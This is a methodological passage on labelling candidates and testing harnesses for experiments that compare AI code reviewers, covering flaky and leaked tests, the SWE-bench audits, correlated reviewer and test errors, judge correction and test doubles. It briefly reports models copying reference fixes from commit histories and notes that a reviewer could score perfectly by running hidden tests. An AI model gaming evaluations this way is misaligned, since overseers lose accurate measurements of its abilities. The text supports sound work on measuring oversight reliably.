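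Experimenters can look for random test failures by repeating the tests. Wu and colleagues describe an earlier study, PatchDiff, that ran each patch and its reference solution 20 times on the same input. It recorded a difference only if one of the two passed every time and the other failed at least once. A test that fails at random 5% of the time will still pass all 20 runs with probability 0.95²⁰, or 36%. To have a 95% chance of seeing such a failure, an experimenter needs 59 runs.

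Errors in the software around the tests can mislabel candidates even when the tests themselves are sound. In some early research on automatic program repair, researchers tested patches to the PHP interpreter with a script that ran on the patched interpreter, so a patch could affect its own test results. More recently, the UTBoost project corrected the program that reads SWE-bench's test logs. According to Wu and colleagues, this correction alone changed the results of 79 patches on SWE-bench Verified and 64 on a smaller, overlapping set.

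A missing package or a timeout can also make a good patch fail. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a page on its own runs of the benchmark, reports that the research group uses only the 484 of 500 tasks it has validated on its infrastructure. Experimenters should record a run that never reached the tests as an error, not as a faulty patch. They can catch many such problems with scripted checks of the scoring software before any reviewer sees a candidate.

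### Leaked tests and fixes

An author who can see the tests can write a patch that satisfies only those tests. If a test for the `isnull` task uses the integer 1, the patch could reject 1 as a special case and still accept 0. Hiding the test code doesn't prevent this if the author can submit many versions and learn whether each one passed. Wu and colleagues count a test as visible if its results guide the search for a solution, even if the author never sees the code.

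Models can also find and copy the reference solution. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* mentions that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, dropped SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench, after finding that some models had copied solutions from the projects' commit histories. A copied fix probably gets the right label, because the developers accepted it, but it contributes nothing to a study of the mistakes models make by themselves.

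A reviewer with access to the hidden tests can get a perfect score by running them and reporting the results, even when the tests mislabel some candidates.

### The SWE-bench audits

These problems are common even in carefully checked benchmarks. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented 500 tasks selected from a pool of 1,699. Three annotators rated each task in the pool, partly on whether its tests might reject valid solutions.

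In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that it was abandoning the benchmark. It had audited the 138 tasks that its model o3 didn't solve consistently, with at least six experienced engineers reviewing each task. At least 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%) had tests that reject working solutions.

The 59.4% can't be extrapolated to all 500 tasks, because OpenAI picked tasks that a strong model had trouble with, and over-strict tests are one cause of trouble. The audit establishes a minimum of 82 in 500, or 16.4%, but it doesn't show how many of the other 362 tasks have flawed tests. Over-strict tests are probably rarer among those tasks, since o3 passed them consistently, but tests with missing cases could be as common or more common, because they are easy to pass.

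OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew that recommendation in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken. Aggarwal and Hu report that this estimate covers the 731 public tasks and summarises two results, 27.4% from an automated pipeline and 34.1% from human annotators. "Broken" is a wider category here than in February because it includes vague or misleading task descriptions as well as over-strict tests, so comparing this estimate with February's doesn't show which benchmark is better.

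One writer in the LessWrong discussion *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* independently audited the whole set and estimated that 15–24% of its tasks are unsolvable. The estimates differ, but even the lowest would mean that on more than 100 tasks a correct patch might be labeled incorrect.

### Making the tests stronger

Yu and colleagues looked for the opposite error, faulty patches that had passed, on SWE-bench Verified. They used GPT-5 to write additional tests. It first wrote tests for lines that the fix affected but the existing tests never ran. It then wrote altered versions of the reference solution that still passed but were meant to contain a subtle mistake, along with a test to reject each one. Three models voted on whether each altered version was wrong or just a different way to solve the problem.

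The researchers read the new tests for all 500 tasks and found that in 53 of them the tests depended on details of the reference solution. They had told the model to avoid this and had added a separate step to remove such details, so the problem is evidently hard to prevent. The top 30 agents on the leaderboard had produced 11,041 patches that passed the original tests. After the researchers corrected the faulty new tests, the enlarged test sets rejected 2,184 of these patches (19.8%).

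Without the 53 tasks, the number of rejections falls to 1,683. Those tasks, about a tenth of the set, therefore supplied 501 rejections, nearly a quarter of the total. They may allow more mistakes than most tasks do, or the corrected tests may still be too strict.

Yu and colleagues report a false-negative rate of 10.6% (53 of 500). Wu and colleagues object that this is the share of tasks with problematic new tests, not the share of good patches that the tests reject. Nobody has measured the second share. Yu and colleagues examined 100 of the rejected patches by hand and attributed 47 to faulty logic and 35 to incomplete fixes. Many of the 2,184 are therefore probably wrong, but whether a fix is incomplete depends on what the task required, as with the integer password.

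### Making the tests looser

Aggarwal and Hu (November 2026) did the reverse. They had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol read each task's text and tests and judge whether some reasonable correct solution would fail. They flagged a task only if both models thought so. On tasks whose status was already known, this procedure flagged 100 of 112 over-strict ones and 4 of 94 sound ones. On the full benchmarks, it flagged 117 of 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified (23%) and 258 of 731 in SWE-bench Pro (35%).

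The researchers used real patches to check whether the tests had failed any correct ones, since an opinion from two models doesn't prove that. They collected 2,186 patches from the 30 best submissions, covering 108 of the flagged tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Each patch had failed at least one fail-to-pass test but no pass-to-pass test. Opus 5.5 then loosened the tests without seeing the patches. The loosened tests still had to reject the unfixed code and accept both the reference solution and the patches that had already passed.

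Loosening a test lets more patches through even if the test was sound. The researchers therefore repeated the procedure on 79 tasks that neither model had flagged. In one version they forced Opus 5.5 to loosen something, and in another they allowed it to decline.

| Tasks | Instructions to Opus 5.5 | Failed patches | Share that now pass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | Shown the judges' objections, may decline | 2,186 | 61% |
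| Flagged | Not shown the objections, may decline | 2,186 | 49% |
| Not flagged | Must loosen one requirement | 417 | 29% |
| Not flagged | Not shown any objections, may decline | 417 | 0% |

The difference between 61% and 29% has a 95% interval of 14 to 50 points, so flagged tests are more likely to reject good patches. In the forced version, 96 of the 120 patches that passed came from five tasks. The researchers inspected a few patches from each, and in four of the five tasks these patches fixed the reported case but missed a related one. Some of the 1,331 patches that passed on the flagged tasks are probably incomplete in the same way, which makes the 61% less reliable.

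The 0% is weaker evidence than it seems because Opus 5.5 was both the editor and one of the two judges. When it left an unflagged task's tests unchanged, it was partly repeating its earlier verdict.

The checks on the loosened tests ensure that the tests are no stricter than before and still reject the unfixed code, but they don't ensure that the tests reject every bad patch. For instance, the loosened Pylint test would also accept `/tmp/pylint`, a location that nothing in the issue supports.

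### Two corrections in opposite directions

Both studies include the same leaderboard entry, the coding agent TRAE with the model Doubao-Seed-Code. Its patches passed the original tests on 78.8% of tasks. That score falls to 62.2% with Yu and colleagues' stronger tests, and rises to 87.8% if every patch that passes Aggarwal and Hu's relaxed tests counts as correct.

The same patches get different scores depending on which errors the experimenter looks for. Neither new figure is the agent's true score, because Yu and colleagues regraded only patches that had passed, and Aggarwal and Hu regraded only patches that had failed. Aggarwal and Hu describe their gains as upper bounds. An experimenter who uses SWE-bench labels to score reviewers should expect the set to include both wrong patches that passed and correct patches that failed, and correcting one kind of error doesn't correct the other.

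Dobrovolskii and colleagues tried to correct both kinds at once. In 63 of their tasks, the repair left the description unchanged, so they could grade the same Opus 5.5 patches, three per task, with the old tests and the new ones. The share that passed rose from 29.1% to 67.2%, or from about 55 to about 127 of 189 patches. This is a net increase of about 72, but some patches, like the Cardano one, moved the other way, so the repair changed at least 72 labels.

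The 63 tasks aren't typical of benchmarks, because they come from a pool that the researchers had deliberately opened to tasks with repairable flaws. Opus 5.5 was also one of the models that helped refine the tests towards the end. But the score for patches by a smaller model, Qwen 3.8 27B, rose as well, from 15.2% to 31.0%. The paper doesn't list that model among those that wrote or revised the tests.

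### Letting a model write the tests

Models now write and repair many of these tests cheaply. Aggarwal and Hu spent $138 on all the model calls in their study. But a model can misread the task and write tests that enforce the misreading.

Mislabelling is especially serious when the task rests on a false premise. Suppose a user reports as a bug that an invoicing program rounds 2.5 to 2 instead of 3. The program rounds halves to the nearest even number on purpose, and its documentation explains why. If the model writing the hidden test and the agent writing the patch both take the report at face value, the test will be `assert round_amount(2.5) == 3` and the patch will pass it. A careful reviewer rejects the patch because it breaks documented behaviour, and the experimenter wrongly records the rejection as a false alarm.

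The usual checks don't help here. The test fails on the original code and passes with the patch, as a fail-to-pass test should. Repeated runs give the same result. If a model also wrote the reference solution from the same report, that solution passes too.

Such a task reverses the scoring for noticing that a request makes no sense, an ability that oversight experiments are often meant to measure. It also favours reviewers that read tasks the same way as the model that wrote the tests. A reviewer built on that model could look better than its competitors just because it makes the same assumption. Using a different model to write the tests may reduce this advantage, but two models can accept the same false premise.

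Some evidence shows how far model-written tests can diverge from official ones, but it comes from older models and isn't specific to false premises. Wu and colleagues cite an experiment with 449 tasks in which a system wrote tests for patches by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Of the patches that passed these tests, 50 of 229 by Claude 3.7 Sonnet (22%) and 58 of 176 by GPT-4o (33%) failed the official tests. After the models revised their patches in response to the generated tests, more patches passed them, but the share of those that failed the official tests rose to 25% and 36%. The official tests also have flaws, so not every disagreement is a mistake by the model.

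### How to build the tests

The test writer should start with the task, before looking at the reference solution, and check the task's factual claims against the code and documentation. They should then write the tests, note beside each assertion the sentence in the task or the existing behaviour that justifies it, and remove any assertion that has no justification. For the `isnull` task, this would keep the tests for "yes", 1 and `True` and remove the one for the exact error message, unless the task specifies that message.

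The next step is to collect several solutions that appear correct, written by people or models that haven't seen one another's work. If one fails, either the solution is wrong or the test is too strict, and someone has to find out which. Asking the same model for five solutions may produce five versions of one idea, so it helps to check that they differ in approach. In the table at the beginning, only the version with `is` shows that the message test is unfair.

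The next step is to run the tests on solutions that are wrong on purpose. These should include one that handles only the example in the task, one that leaves out a related case, and one that solves the problem by breaking something else, like the version of `isnull` that rejects every value. Each should fail for the intended reason.

Passing with the reference solution and failing without it is a much weaker standard than sorting other patches correctly. Wu and colleagues' benchmark, SWEPatchTest, ran model-written tests on large pools of other patches. The best system's tests separated the original code from the reference solution on 59.29% of tasks, but they did this and also sorted every sampled patch correctly on only 9.21%. The patch labels came from official tests, so they contain errors too, and one wrong label is enough to make a task count as a failure. Even so, most of the tests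 that separated the original code from the reference solution didn't sort all the other patches correctly.

Rerunning the tests on the original code, the reference solution and the alternatives, in a fresh environment each time, can reveal tests whose results change. Experimenters can then remove or repair those tests, preferably before storing the labels, since a later rerun might change the label of a candidate that reviewers have already judged.

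At least two people should settle the disputed cases without knowing what the reviewers in the experiment said, and they should work independently at first. They should also examine some undisputed cases, because a wrong label that every reviewer agrees with would otherwise escape notice. Dobrovolskii and colleagues asked two engineers to look for defects in 65 tasks. The engineers gave the same verdict on only 40, which is little better than chance given how often each found a defect. In 21 of the 25 disagreements, they eventually agreed that the task was defective, usually because one had seen a problem that the other had missed. The people settling disputed cases should therefore compare their evidence rather than just vote.

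Models can help choose which cases people look at. In the same audit, three models together rejected 49 of the 51 tasks that the engineers finally judged defective. They also rejected 7 of the 14 acceptable ones, so they are useful for finding possible problems but a poor substitute for the engineers' final judgment.

Some candidates will remain undecided because the task doesn't say what the program should do. The PatchDiff researchers inspected 77 patches that behaved differently from the reference solution. They judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct, and were uncertain about the other 51. Labeling any of those 51 correct or incorrect would have been a guess. Labeling such candidates "undecidable" instead keeps them out of both the catch rate and the false-alarm rate. The experimenter should set the rule for assigning this label in the analysis plan and report how many candidates received it.

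## How labelling and matching errors distort a comparison of reviewers

Even after careful checking, some candidates will carry the wrong label. Although the experimenter scores every reviewer against the same labels, these errors can lower one reviewer's score more than another's, sometimes by enough to put the worse reviewer first.

### Independent errors

Take 100 patches, of which 40 are really faulty and 60 really correct. The hidden tests miss 10 of the faulty patches and reject 6 of the correct ones:

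| | Really faulty | Really correct | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Labeled faulty | 30 | 6 | 36 |
| Labeled correct | 10 | 54 | 64 |

Reviewers A and B both reject 5% of the correct patches, but A catches 90% of the faulty ones and B catches 60%. Suppose for now that the reviewers' errors are independent of the tests' errors, given whether each patch is correct. Each reviewer is then as likely to catch a fault that the tests miss as one that they detect, and as likely to reject a correct patch that passes the tests as one that fails them.

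Among the 36 patches labeled faulty, A rejects on average 27 of the 30 that are actually faulty and 0.3 of the 6 that are correct, so its apparent catch rate is 27.3/36 = 76%. Among the 64 labeled correct, A rejects on average 9 of the 10 that are actually faulty and 2.7 of the 54 that are correct, so its apparent false-alarm rate is 11.7/64 = 18%. The same calculation gives B an apparent catch rate of 51% and false-alarm rate of 14%.

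Reviewer A appears to raise more false alarms than reviewer B, although their true rates are equal. About three quarters of A's apparent false alarms are real faults that the tests missed. B catches fewer of those faults, so fewer of its correct reports are miscounted as false alarms.

For the general formula, let u be the share of patches labeled faulty that really are faulty (30/36), and v the share of patches labeled correct that are really faulty (10/64). For a reviewer with true catch rate c and true false-alarm rate f,

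apparent catch rate = u × c + (1 − u) × f

apparent false-alarm rate = v × c + (1 − v) × f

The difference between these two rates is (u − v) × (c − f). As long as the labels are better than chance, u is larger than v, so the difference puts reviewers in the right order. Balanced accuracy depends only on this difference, so it also ranks them correctly. In the example, A stays ahead, but the lead in balanced accuracy shrinks from 15 points to about 10, so the experimenter needs more patches to detect it.

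An experimenter who knows the tests' error rates can solve the equations for c and f. Sherwin (2022), in *Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications*, derived the equivalent formulas for medical tests and gave an example that shows how much the result depends on the assumed error rates. A new test appears to detect 76% of ill patients and clear 80% of healthy ones. If the method that supplied the labels detects 90% and clears 85%, the corrected figures for the new test are 91% and 86%. If it detects 75% and clears 90%, the corrected figures are 85% and 100%. The 100% is rounded down from 101.5%, and since a rate can't exceed 100%, this suggests that the assumptions don't quite fit the data.

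A few wrong labels can greatly distort results when reviewers rarely miss anything. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) asked 12 models to review 120 hardware designs written in Verilog, each in a correct and a buggy version. An audit of buggy versions that had only just failed simulation found six that worked exactly like the correct ones and failed because of quirks in the simulator. Those six were 5% of the supposed bugs but accounted for half of the bugs that the models had apparently missed. They also made most of the models seem to miss 30–50% of the bugs written by one code generator, when all of these misses came from three of the six mislabeled designs.

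### Shared mistakes

It is often unrealistic to assume that the tests and the reviewer miss faults independently, because subtle faults are hard for both to detect. Suppose B still catches 24 of the 40 faults, but all 24 are among the 30 that the tests detect. B's apparent catch rate rises to 68% and its apparent false-alarm rate falls to 4%. B now beats A on balanced accuracy, 0.82 to 0.79, although neither reviewer's true rates have changed.

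| Reviewer | True catch rate | True false-alarm rate | Apparent catch rate | Apparent false-alarm rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, independent of the tests | 90% | 5% | 76% | 18% |
| B, independent of the tests | 60% | 5% | 51% | 14% |
| B, catching only faults the tests detect | 60% | 5% | 68% | 4% |
| A perfect reviewer | 100% | 0% | 83% | 16% |
| A reviewer that repeats the tests' verdicts | 75% | 10% | 100% | 0% |

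In the last two rows, a reviewer gets a perfect score by making all the same mistakes as the tests, so a reviewer that makes no mistakes scores lower.

Medical researchers have studied the same problem. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives an example in which the reference method detects only half of all cases. A new test that detects 80% of cases appears to detect 96% if its misses have a correlation of 0.4 with the reference's misses. In simulations comparing two tests, *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* found that the bias in the difference between them could be fairly small. It became large only when one test's errors were strongly correlated with the reference's and the other test's were not.

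An oversight experiment can easily produce that situation, for example when a model from the same family as one of the reviewers wrote the hidden tests. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a model marking other models' answers overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same provider, because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten model judges, and a stronger correlation among highly accurate frontier models, including models from different providers.

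A shared reference solution has a similar effect. If the tests accept only the approach taken in that solution, a reviewer that has seen it, or remembers it from training, may also reject good alternatives. The experimenter will count those rejections as catches.

The tests can also repeat the candidate's mistakes if the model that writes them sees the candidate's code first. Konstantinou (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, found that models' tests detect fewer faults when written after faulty code than when written independently. In *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026), only about 3% of the tests that models wrote from buggy code failed on that code and passed on the fixed version. When the tests miss a fault, the faulty code can be labelled correct, and a reviewer that misses the same fault gets credit for accepting it.

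A reviewer that runs a project's visible tests and relies on them will also tend to miss what the hidden tests miss, because the same developers often write both sets and leave out the same cases.

Giving both reviewers the same candidates doesn't reduce this bias, because it comes from how each reviewer's errors relate to the labels. The correction formulas don't help either, since they assume the errors are independent. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* tested several such methods on simulated data with dependent errors, and all performed poorly.

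### Matching remarks to known faults

When a reviewer returns a list of remarks instead of a verdict, somebody has to decide which remarks describe which known faults. That decision can be wrong even when the list of faults is right.

The matching rule can be strict or loose. *PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) counts two bug reports as a match if fixing the underlying cause of either would also fix the other. Song used a points system in which a remark earns 3 points for naming the same line as a planted error, or 1 point for naming a line within five of it. It can also earn up to 4 points for sharing the error's keywords and 1 point for naming the same type of error. Two points are enough for a match, so a complaint about a variable's name counts as catching a calculation error on the same line.

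Song's rule may also have been less accurate for some reviewers than for others. The work and the descriptions of the planted errors were in Korean. In the first run, 20 of the author model's 30 fresh-session reviews were in English, while most of the other reviews were in Korean. An English remark shares few keywords with a Korean description, so the rule may have missed some of the author model's catches. Song didn't check the matches by hand, and the size of any effect is unknown.

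Remarks that match nothing on the list may still be true. Paina and colleagues asked coding agents to look for bugs in 20 software projects, then compared their findings with 2,457 bugs that the maintainers fixed over the following 18 months. At most 8.1% of any model's findings matched one of those bugs. But when a panel of models tried to demonstrate a sample of the reported bugs, it confirmed 84% of those that had matched nothing. The researchers graded 180 findings without knowing the panel's verdicts, and agreed with the panel on 93% of the 131 findings that neither had judged inconclusive.

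Most of the apparent false alarms were therefore real bugs. The difference between models was also hard to see from the list. The panel confirmed 64–73% of the findings from three models and 89–95% of those from the others, but the share of findings that matched the list varied by only about three points.

*CR-Bench-v2* (2026) deals with this by reporting both the share of tasks in which at least one comment identifies the known defect and a usefulness rate, which also credits valid comments about anything else. The usefulness rate depends on what the judge counts as useful, so several judges score the same stored comments.

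Another option is to have reviewers assess two versions of the same paper, only one of which contains an inserted problem. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested AI reviewers this way in *More Criticism Does Not Make a Better Review*. One reviewer used extra computation to look for more concerns, and another used about the same amount to recheck the concerns it already had. The first found 96.7% of the inserted problems and the second found 95.8%, but the first raised false concerns on 10.8% of the clean versions, compared with 3.3% for the second.

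Reviewers who write long lists of remarks also get more credit by accident. If each remark has a 0.5% chance of being matched to a particular fault that the reviewer didn't notice, a list of 21 remarks has a 10% chance of earning the reviewer credit for that fault (1 − 0.995²¹), and a list of 69 has a 29% chance.

### Testing the judges in the Elephant-Goldfish study

After string matching proved unreliable in the pilot of the design-document experiment, Farrag had three models from different families judge whether each finding described a given defect. The models weren't shown which review condition had produced the findings.

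Farrag tested these judges with two kinds of control. A model from a fourth family wrote findings that correctly described the planted defects, and Farrag presented them to the judges both alone and among other findings. The judges recognised 3,362 of 3,384 (99.3%). Farrag also gave the judges six sham defects per document, describing defects that nobody had planted, so any match to one was probably a mistake. The judges matched a finding to 26 of 2,256 shams (1.2%).

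The errors were more common with the five-stage review, though. Its final reports supplied 282 of the 2,256 chances for a sham match but 11 of the 26 credits, a rate of 3.9%, compared with 0.8% for the other conditions combined. Longer lists can't explain this, because the five-stage reports contained slightly fewer findings than the single reviews did. Perhaps merging several reviewers' remarks produces broader findings that are easier to match.

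Length did seem to matter when Farrag added the reports from the individual stages to the final ones. The catch rate rose from 44.9% to 52.0%, but the judges also credited 24 of the 282 shams, up from 11. Part of the increase in catches was therefore probably accidental.

The judges' instructions also affected the measured difference. An earlier version led them to credit more than 5% of the shams in the first 12 five-stage reports, so Farrag clarified how closely a finding had to match a defect, then froze the wording before the judges assessed the other 35 documents. The five-stage review caught 7.8 percentage points fewer defects than the single review under the new instructions, after correction for the judges' errors. The difference was 3.9 points under the old instructions, and its interval included zero.

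### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Farrag corrected the scores with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Let θ be the share of faults that a reviewer really reports, s the share of planted findings that the judge credits, and f the share of sham defects that it credits. The judge credits a reported fault with probability s and an unreported one with probability f, so the observed catch rate is

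p = s × θ + f × (1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives

θ = (p − f) / (s − f)

Suppose reviewer X writes short lists and has an observed catch rate of 50%, while reviewer Y writes long lists and has an observed catch rate of 54%. The judge credits 95% of planted findings for both, but it credits 2% of shams for X and 12% for Y. The corrected rates are (0.50 − 0.02)/(0.95 − 0.02) = 52% for X and (0.54 − 0.12)/(0.95 − 0.12) = 51% for Y, so Y no longer leads. Using the average sham rate for both reviewers would have preserved Y's lead, which is why the controls have to cover each condition separately. In Farrag's experiment, correcting each condition separately widened the gap between the five-stage and single reviews from 5.4 to 7.8 points.

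The formula assumes that the judge's error rates on the controls also apply to the reviewers' own findings. A control finding that describes a defect clearly is easier to recognise than a vague remark by a real reviewer, so s may be too high. If a reviewer wrongly claims that a document has one of the sham defects, the judge correctly matches the claim to that defect, but the match still counts towards f. Farrag acknowledges both problems but had no independent human labels to measure them.

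*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the correction also becomes unstable when s and f are close. With s = 0.60 and f = 0.40, an error of 3 points in p becomes an error of 15 points in θ. The confidence interval should therefore include the uncertainty in s and f, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a method for calculating such an interval. *Catching One in Five* (2026) adds that the rates have to refer to the same unit, so an experimenter who scores faults can't use a sham rate measured per remark.

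People can check the judge by labeling real findings themselves. In *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026), two doctoral students in security independently labeled 50 randomly chosen findings without seeing the judge's decisions. The judge's decisions matched theirs on 48, and it rejected two findings that both students had accepted. This is good evidence that the judge was fairly accurate overall, but the findings came from five methods, and about ten per method is too few to show whether the judge was equally accurate for each.

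### Bounds and adjudication

An experimenter who can't defend the independence assumption can report bounds. In the example with 100 patches, A rejects about 27 of the 36 patches labeled faulty and 12 of the 64 labeled correct. The experimenter may know that 6 labels in the first group and 10 in the second are wrong, but not which ones. This means 40 patches are actually faulty. At worst, A's 27 rejections include all 6 correct patches and its other 12 include none of the 10 faulty ones, so it caught 21 faults. At best, it caught 27 + 10 = 37. A's true catch rate is therefore between 52.5% and 92.5%. For B, which rejects about 18 and 9, the range is 30% to 67.5%. The ranges overlap, so these counts alone don't show which reviewer is better.

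To narrow the ranges, adjudicators have to find out which labels are wrong, and the obvious cases to check are those where a reviewer disagrees with the tests. The adjudicators shouldn't know which condition a verdict or remark came from, because they may give more credit to a reviewer they trust. Removing names isn't always enough, since a report's format or style can also identify its source. If a reviewer supplied evidence, such as an input that makes a program fail, the adjudicators can examine it without knowing who found it.

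Models may not be able to settle the hardest cases. Farrag's old and new judging instructions gave different results on 114 decisions, and two other models that reviewed those decisions disagreed with each other on 81.

Checking only the cases where a reviewer disagrees with the tests also biases the comparison. Suppose the adjudicators correctly resolve all of A's disagreements with the tests and all of B's. A's measured catch rate is then 92% and B's is 67%, compared with true rates of 90% and 60%. B's rate rises more because B and the tests both missed 4 of the faults, and those patches are still labeled correct.

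The US Food and Drug Administration advises against rechecking only the cases where two tests disagree in its guidance on diagnostic tests. In its example, a new test and an imperfect comparison test agree on 211 of 220 patients, but both are wrong about 7 of those 211. If researchers resolve only the 9 disagreements, the new test appears to detect 45 of 46 ill patients (98%), but it actually detects 44 of 51 (86%). Even resolving disagreements by coin toss would raise the apparent agreement, because cases can move from disagreement to agreement but not the other way.

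Mahmud's audit of explanations has a similar gap. Two models checked the explanations for 1,309 correct verdicts of "buggy" without being shown which reviewer had given each one, and a third settled their disagreements. They labeled 94% as naming the real bug. A person then checked every explanation that the models had labeled as describing a nonexistent bug, but not the ones they had approved. All three models were also among the 12 reviewers, so they may have approved mistaken explanations that they would have given themselves.

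The remedy is to also adjudicate a random sample of the agreements. *Some issues in resolution using an imperfect gold standard* gives a statistical method for this design that doesn't assume independent errors. For example, if the tests and the reviewers all accept 80 patches, adjudicators might check 20 of them and find one fault. Each checked patch represents four, so the estimate is 4 missed faults among the 80. The 95% interval runs from almost none to about 20 because the sample is so small, so an experimenter who expects many shared mistakes should check more patches.

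The adjudicated labels should then apply to every reviewer. If reviewer A finds a fault that the tests missed, the experimenter should also count it as a miss for any reviewer that accepted the patch.

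## Checking the harness with test doubles before any model is run

A harness can distort a comparison even when the candidates and their labels are sound. It might drop the longest patches in one condition, read an unclear reply as an acceptance, or attach a label to the wrong patch, and the scores could still look plausible. An experimenter can find many of these errors before paying for any model calls by replacing the model with simple programs. The score each program should get is easy to work out by hand, so any other score means the harness has a fault.

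Programmers call such a stand-in a *test double*, by analogy with a stunt double in a film. Gerard Meszaros named and classified the kinds of test double in his book *xUnit Test Patterns*, and Martin Fowler's writing made the terms widely known. Four kinds are useful here:

- A *stub* returns prepared answers, such as "accept" for every patch.
- A *fake* really works but takes a shortcut that would be unsuitable in live use, such as keeping its whole database in memory.
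- A *spy* returns prepared answers and also records every call it receives.
- A *mock* comes with a list of the calls it should receive and fails the test if the actual calls differ.

A stub is enough to check the scoring. A spy also saves the exact message each reviewer would have received, so the experimenter can confirm that it contains the whole candidate and doesn't contain the label. If two conditions should differ only in whether the reviewer sees the agent's log, the experimenter can check this by comparing the saved messages. A mock can check the number of calls. In the main comparisons by Guo and colleagues, each model votes five times on a patch, so a mock that fails unless it receives exactly five calls would expose a harness that collects a sixth vote. A fake could be a small local server that accepts requests in the model provider's format, so that the test also covers the network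 code.

### Stand-ins for candidates and reviewers

Doubles can replace the candidates as well as the reviewers. A basic set contains a solution known to be correct, one known to be wrong, and an empty one. For the Django `isnull` task, the correct patch could use `isinstance(value, bool)`, the wrong one could use `value in (True, False)`, and the empty one would leave the code unchanged. The harness should label the first patch correct and the other two faulty.

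If the harness labels the correct patch faulty, it may be failing to apply patches, or the test environment may lack a package. If it labels the empty patch correct, it may be testing the wrong copy of the project or counting a crashed run as a pass. Deliberately wrong solutions also help to strengthen hidden tests, but here they are for checking that the harness applies the patch, runs the tests and stores the result.

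The reviewer doubles test every step after labelling. Suppose 40 of the set's 100 candidates are faulty. *Accuracy* is the share of all candidates whose verdict matches the label.

| Reviewer double | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always accepts | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Always rejects | 100% | 100% | 40% |
| Tosses a seeded coin | About 50% | About 50% | About 50% |
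| Always gives the right answer | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Times out or replies in a broken format | None | None | None (100 errors) |

An expected score of "about 50%" is too loose for a test. With 100 candidates, the coin's accuracy has a standard deviation of 5 points, so it can easily land anywhere between 40% and 60%, a range that includes the scores of the first two doubles. With a fixed seed, the coin gives the same verdicts every time, so the experimenter can work out its exact score separately. Computing each toss from the seed and the candidate's name keeps the verdicts the same even if the harness makes its calls in a different order.

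The last row needs particular care. If the harness turns unreadable replies into acceptances, a reviewer that never gives a usable answer scores 60% and looks weak but functional. If the harness turns them into rejections, the same reviewer has a catch rate of 100%. Song's study had a similar problem because it scored failed calls as empty reviews. A harness should record such a call as an error, and the analysis plan can then determine how errors affect the scores.

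The experimenter should also run each double in every review condition. Its verdicts don't depend on the instructions or the extra information, so its scores should be the same in all of them. Suppose one condition sends longer messages and the harness silently drops 10 correct patches that no longer fit. The double that always accepts then gets 50 out of 90 right (56%) in that condition, compared with 60% in the others. With real models, the experimenter could easily mistake that gap for an effect of the review method.

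When reviewers return lists of remarks, the equivalent doubles are one that returns no remarks, one that returns only irrelevant remarks, and one that returns the stored description of every planted fault. The first two should get no credit, and the third should get full credit.

### Swapped labels

Mixing up the two labels is an easy mistake. One program might store 1 for "the tests passed" while another reads 1 as "faulty". This table shows the accuracy of each double with correct labels and with swapped ones:

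| Reviewer double | 40 of 100 faulty: correct labels | 40 of 100 faulty: swapped labels | 50 of 100 faulty: correct labels | 50 of 100 faulty: swapped labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always accepts | 60% | 40% | 50% | 50% |
| Always rejects | 40% | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| Gives the answers in the label file | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gives answers that a person wrote down separately | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

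If 40 of 100 candidates are faulty, the double that always accepts exposes the swap because its accuracy is 40% instead of 60%. If 50 are faulty, its accuracy is 50% with or without the swap. Balancing the set, though otherwise sensible, therefore removes this check.

The double in the third row takes its answers from the label file. It scores 100% however wrong the file is, because the harness compares the file with itself. This double can show that verdicts pass through the harness correctly, but it can't test the labels. Testing them requires a few handmade candidates whose answers come from a source other than that file.

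Handmade candidates also reveal errors that don't change the number of faulty labels. Suppose a sorting mistake gives every candidate the label of the next one in the list. The set still has 40 faulty labels, so the first two doubles get their expected scores. If the list is in random order, a reviewer that gives the true answers scores only about 52%. If the faulty candidates all come first, only the two labels at the boundaries are wrong, and the same reviewer scores 98%. So the check should pass only if this reviewer gets a perfect score.

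### A gate in code

An experimenter can collect these checks in a *gate*, a script that has to finish without an error before the harness may call a real model. This version uses five handmade patches for the `isnull` task:

```
# Answers written by hand. The harness has no access to this table.
answers = {
    "isinstance_check": "correct",   # isinstance(value, bool)
    "identity_check":   "correct",   # value is True or value is False
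    "type_check":       "correct",   # type(value) is bool
    "membership_check": "faulty",    # value in (True, False)
    "empty_patch":      "faulty",    # leaves the code unchanged
}
names = list(answers)

for name in names:
    assert harness.label(name) == answers[name]

for condition in conditions:
    run = lambda double: harness.review(double, names, condition)
    assert run(always_accept).right == 3
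    assert run(always_reject).right == 2
    assert run(hand_written_answers).right == 5
    assert run(seeded_coin).verdicts == saved_coin_verdicts
    assert run(broken_reply).errors == 5
    assert run(no_reply).errors == 5
```

Each `assert` stops the script if its condition is false. The set has three correct patches and two faulty ones so that swapping the labels also changes the scores of the first two reviewer doubles. The gate takes little time, so it makes sense to rerun it after every change to the harness.

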